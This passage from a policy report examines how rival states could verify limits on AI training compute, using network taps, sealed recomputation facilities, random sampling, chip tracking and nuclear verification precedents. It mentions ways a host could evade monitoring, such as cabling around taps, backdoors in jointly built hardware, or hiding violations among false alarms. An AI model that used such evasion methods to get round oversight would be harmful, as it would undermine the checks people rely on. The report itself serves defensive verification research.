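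The experiment is a closer match for a compute agreement than anything the center organized. Two rival powers tested their instruments on real weapons, and the results bore on a limit that each suspected the other of breaking. But it took place six years before the center opened, so the center deserves no credit for it. It also came fourteen years after the treaty, so the two governments had already agreed on what to limit, whereas no such limit exists for AI compute. The experiment may have made ratification easier, though relations were improving anyway.

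### A verification project inside a laboratory

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closest to proposing a new role for Sandia in AI verification. In the paper's scenario, the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. If the work began to look too dangerous, Washington might want to agree with China to slow down, but could do so only if each country could check the other. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends setting up a verification project in advance at one of the Energy Department's laboratories.

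Sandia is a possible host because it already lists remote sensing and verification among its research priorities. Its staff could study whether a data center's energy use reveals a forbidden training run, or whether remote sensors can find undeclared data centers. They would also work on controls built into chips, with help from the chip designer NVIDIA. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks such controls are necessary because permitted and forbidden computing would look the same to an inspector walking through a data center.

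The project would be separate from the secret AGI program and have looser security clearance requirements, so that foreign researchers could join. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests working with similar efforts abroad, such as Britain's Safeguarded AI program, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment to show that adversaries can develop verification together while they compete.

The proposal does not mention the center. Its case for Sandia rests on the laboratory's engineers and leaves out its history of hosting rivals. But the project would need that experience if it brought in Chinese researchers as well as British ones. China might refuse to trust even an excellent device if an American laboratory built it alone.

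### Research that rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) compare the risks of such joint work in four research areas: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure, and tests of what AI systems can do. For each area, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation.

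Bucknall and colleagues argue for verification on the grounds that it mostly confirms claims someone has already made. Finding out what data a company used to train a model could reveal its secrets, but checking whether it used a dataset it has already named reveals much less. Likewise, a method for proving how much compute a training run used probably does nothing to make the resulting model more capable. They compare this with Open Skies, under which countries accept surveillance flights that carry only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

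They also think both sides are more likely to trust, and so use, a system they developed together. This resembles the center's rule about sharing technology, although they do not cite the center or mention Sandia. Their historical examples include the Joint Verification Experiment and an American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

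Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that verification technology is much less sensitive than AI models, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that building checks into chips could require deep knowledge of existing hardware. Inspectors might also learn about a data center's security systems and weaknesses. In 1996, China's test site institute had a similar worry about sharing mining data.

A partner could also hide a backdoor in the jointly built system and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would help more with software, which anyone can inspect, than with chips, where malicious changes are harder to see. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that depends less on jointly built systems, in which each side supplies computers it trusts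 and the results are compared.

Bucknall and colleagues also raise the possibility of an international computing cluster for safety research, which could serve as a trial of verification methods. The cluster would resemble the monitoring experiments Pregenzer wanted, since researchers from several countries could practice checking permitted work on it before anyone inspected a national data center. It would be riskier than a weather station in the West Bank, because without good safeguards a partner could use its chips to build something harmful.

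## Applying the center's rules to AI compute

### How a compute agreement could be monitored

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, break the monitoring of a compute agreement into four questions. Did the declared computing happen as its owner claims? Do the models, data and code comply with the rules? Does the declared work account for all the use of known data centers? Does anyone have hidden data centers? They describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four.

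| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips log what they run | Verifiers may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work adds up to the expected total | The analysis probably needs a separate, trusted cluster |
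| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress.

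Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has worked out in detail how taps could operate between rival states. Taps on the cables leading out of each group of AI servers copy all the traffic. For each batch, the tap computes a hash, a short string that does not reveal the data but would change if anyone altered them. Both the state that owns the data center (the host) and the state checking it (the verifier) store the hashes. The host keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and can add a list of what each run of hashes represents, such as a reply to a user or a file download. The host thus commits to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check.

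Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the host feeds the corresponding data into a sealed facility inside its data center. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes, re-runs the declared computation, and screens the result for forbidden uses. Nothing leaves the facility until the clusters' results match. If the results show no problem, the clusters release only the hashes of the records they checked.

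The host could defeat these measures by running a second cable around the taps. Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore monitor the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, and instruments would check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

### Which parts exist

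Network taps are sold commercially. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed with the minimal, software-free circuitry the design requires. The design also requires a filter that removes hidden messages from legitimate traffic. Researchers have built one on a reprogrammable switch, but nobody has built the hardwired version that a treaty would probably require.

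Re-running AI work exactly is hard because chips round off numbers, and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding of a small model in software, but the program is slow. The sealed facility may be the hardest part. Cankaya lists basic questions that are still open, including how to install the rival clusters and power them securely. Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the facility, but one proof for a mid-sized model took one processor 803 seconds.

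Verifiers may also want to know that a machine's memory holds nothing undeclared. They can have the host fill the memory with numbers the verifiers can predict, then request random samples on a deadline too short for the host to recompute them. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo, estimates from the firm's experiments that this would take about 43 minutes for one tray of a current AI server. Including the disks could raise that to more than 24 hours.

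*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites and that the rules cover secret military uses. One scheme in the report needs special hardware in data centers and a separate data center, which both sides have verified, to run confidential checks. Miles Brundage is an author of both this report and RAND's, so the agreement between the two reports is less independent than it looks.

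The comparisons below are this report's interpretation, except where a source is named. Neither Cankaya nor Baker and colleagues present their proposals as applications of the Cooperative Monitoring Center's rules.

### Technology both sides can share

The center wanted monitoring equipment that every party could obtain and understand. This rule applied to the instruments and not to what they monitored, just as nobody in the Sinai had to share the tanks that the sensors were there to detect. AI chips would not meet the rule because of US export controls, but in a compute agreement they would be what is monitored. The agreement could leave the export controls in place as long as both states could inspect the taps, cables and seals.

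Export controls could still cause trouble in the sealed facility, because Washington would have to approve the export if the verifier needed advanced American chips to re-run work in a Chinese data center. Cankaya argues that the verifier does not need identical hardware because software on ordinary processors can reproduce the original arithmetic, though more slowly. The verifier could also use AI chips it does not trust, provided it hides the host's claimed answer from them.

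The instruments are a bigger problem. The center assumed that people who understood a device could find out what it recorded, which is reasonable for a seismic sensor but not for a modern processor. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuitry, and that even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya therefore limits joint inspection to parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters made by fusing strands of glass, and has each side trust only domestically made processors for everything digital.

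*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a software-free measuring circuit that can tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. The circuit is fully analog because inspectors cannot completely examine the tiny features of digital hardware.

This is a narrower kind of sharing than the center taught. Two great powers could do it, but a country without a chip industry would have to rely on someone else's trusted processors, and the center wanted to avoid that kind of dependence.

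### Equal access to secret data

Raw traffic from a data center can contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and customers' conversations. No company or government would give a rival equal access to this traffic.

Nuclear laboratories faced a similar difficulty with plutonium and addressed it with the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only what both sides have agreed to reveal. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes one that a Russian weapons institute in Sarov built under a contract with US nuclear laboratories. It measured the contents of a sealed canister and used red or green lights to show whether the canister held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of two isotopes was below 0.1.

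The Russians had built the machine, so the Americans needed a reason to trust its lights. It therefore had an open mode that displayed the full measurements of unclassified material. At a demonstration in June 2009, the operators measured a known plutonium source in open mode. They then filled in the groove that marked its canister as unclassified and measured it again in secure mode. The American observers watched each day's work on video from a conference room outside the secure area. To show that the recording was genuine, the observers handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, which then appeared on screen. They also chose one of the sources to be measured. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes the reverse arrangement, in which a Russian delegation picked a sample for an American system to remeasure and then examined the equipment.

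Cankaya cites nuclear information barriers as a precedent for the sealed facility. Both process secret evidence and release only an agreed answer, so equal access applies only to the hashes and the verdict. But the Sarov machine ran three fixed checks on a piece of metal. The sealed facility would have to run complicated, changing programs on a company's most valuable data, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A smaller software test has already worked between friendly organizations. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data they kept private from one another.

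*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), a War on the Rocks article, raises a deeper objection. It draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also shows the rival where to strike. A monitor checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites serve the military. Even a series of "compliant" verdicts could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments if someone combined them with satellite images and hiring records. A host that fears this will release less, the verifier will be less certain, and the verifier's government will ask for more access.

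Cankaya's system is designed to control everything that leaves the building. The host sees an exact copy of each message to the verifier and recomputes it to check for smuggled data. The host also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which removes information hidden in the light or the timing. The verifier's sensors on the building can send only an alarm.

This would protect well against the theft of model weights if the engineering works. It would do less to stop others from inferring secrets, because the number of hashes alone would probably show how busy a data center was, and no device can stop an intelligence agency from combining that with what it already knows. Daley thinks it is still conjecture that monitors can separate proof of compliance from a state's other secrets.

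### Odd readings

Suppose that 0.1 percent of a data center's records break the rules, and that checking a bad record always exposes it. The probability that 3,000 random checks all miss is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, so the checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the cheating continues for a second day under the same checks, the chance of escaping detection on both days falls to about 0.25 percent.

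The number of checks does not grow with the size of the data center. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 processors answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 checks would cover roughly one request in 5.7 million. But 0.1 percent of that traffic is still 17 million requests.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1 percent of honest records also fail to match because of a software fault or a flipped bit. The same 3,000 checks would raise about three false alarms, or roughly 1,100 a year if the verifier ran them daily. A cheating host would average about six mismatches per batch and an honest one three. But by chance, the honest host would have six or more about 8 percent of the time, and the cheating host would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Ten times as many checks would separate the two much better, at about 60 mismatches versus 30, but only if both states already knew how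 often honest records fail.

A verifier that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but if it ignored three a day, the host could hide real violations among them. Cankaya recognizes both dangers and says the two sides must agree on steps for determining whether a mismatch came from technical error or malice. He does not specify those steps, and asks what AI verification could learn from weapons inspections.

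The center's way of handling odd readings is only partly useful for AI compute. Its staff expected people on site to settle them, as the Sinai operators did with binoculars. The equivalent for AI compute would be reading the record, which the sealed facility exists to prevent. The parties could instead agree to reveal a little more at each step. They might re-run the record first, then check others from the same machine, then ask the host for its maintenance logs. Examiners approved by both sides would read the record inside the facility only if doubt remained. These steps would need deadlines because, as Daley points out, detection comes too late to serve as a warning if the host has already trained and copied a model.

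The two governments may soon have a place to raise such disputes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They would still need to agree on a method for judging a failed check.

### Finding undeclared compute

Sampling more records will not tell the verifier anything about a data center the host has not declared. The Cooperative Monitoring Center treated shared monitoring as a supplement to each country's own monitoring, and a compute agreement would depend on the latter to find hidden sites.

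Satellites can spot large data centers and their power supplies, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. Harack and colleagues think such methods show broadly how a country is investing but little about its computations. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification.

Power data are more useful at a declared site, where inspectors can compare the electricity used with the work reported. Elsewhere, unexplained demand might suggest where to look, but many other industries use a lot of electricity.

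Chip tracking addresses the problem most directly. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has can ask where the missing ones went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections to locate chips could begin immediately if states allowed access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are ready to use but adds that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Even good tracking would leave gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of tracking and enforcement methods, covers specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used for violations.

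Cloud companies could help find customers who rent chips rather than hide their own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that calculate total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the running time. For example, a thousand chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent for 30 days, perform about 10^24 operations. The companies would have to pool their records, because a customer could split the work among several of them.

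A small secret site could escape all of this monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that cheaters with such sites would still want to use large, monitored clusters because most of the computing power is there. That would give inspectors a second chance to catch them, but it helps less if a small cluster is enough to do harm.

### Trials before an agreement

The center advised rivals to practice on permitted activities first. An AI model that anyone can download could serve the purpose that unclassified plutonium served in Sarov. American and Chinese engineers could run it on a small cluster, tap the traffic, re-run samples and look at everything, since none of it would be secret. They would learn how often honest records fail to match, a rate that was assumed in the false alarm example. They could then close the sealed facility and check whether it produced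 the same results. In a harder trial, one team would hide a forbidden training run for the other to find. A willing company could also let both sides estimate its chip count from satellite images and power data, then reveal the true figure.

Luke (2010) makes a serious argument against starting too early. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* draws lessons from the Sarov project for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Luke found that adversaries can design a monitoring system together, but only for a narrowly defined problem, and considers it a waste of resources to research information barriers without a particular agreement in mind. Although the Sarov partners had already agreed on what to measure, held monthly calls and, early on, met twice a year, the work took much too long, and staff turnover delayed it further.

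Cankaya takes the opposite approach and wants taps that collect enough evidence to check almost any future rule. A trial could avoid the disagreement by adopting a hypothetical rule, just as the center designed reactor monitoring around a hypothetical agreement. A rule that a cluster may answer users' requests but not do any training would be narrow enough.

Engineers have begun trials of this kind, though without rival states. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on one rack of AI servers, and names the Joint Verification Experiment as an inspiration. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 AI chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan attacks on the verification system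 without showing them to Lucid, a startup, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The tests cover where the chips are, how they are used and which model they run. Lucid concedes that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Chinese participation is at an earlier stage. After a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that China had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. Since then, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, has examined how the two countries could cooperate on verification. Dong calls on scientists in both countries to work out checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by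 Tsinghua University. But in no published trial do American and Chinese engineers appear to have worked on the same cluster.
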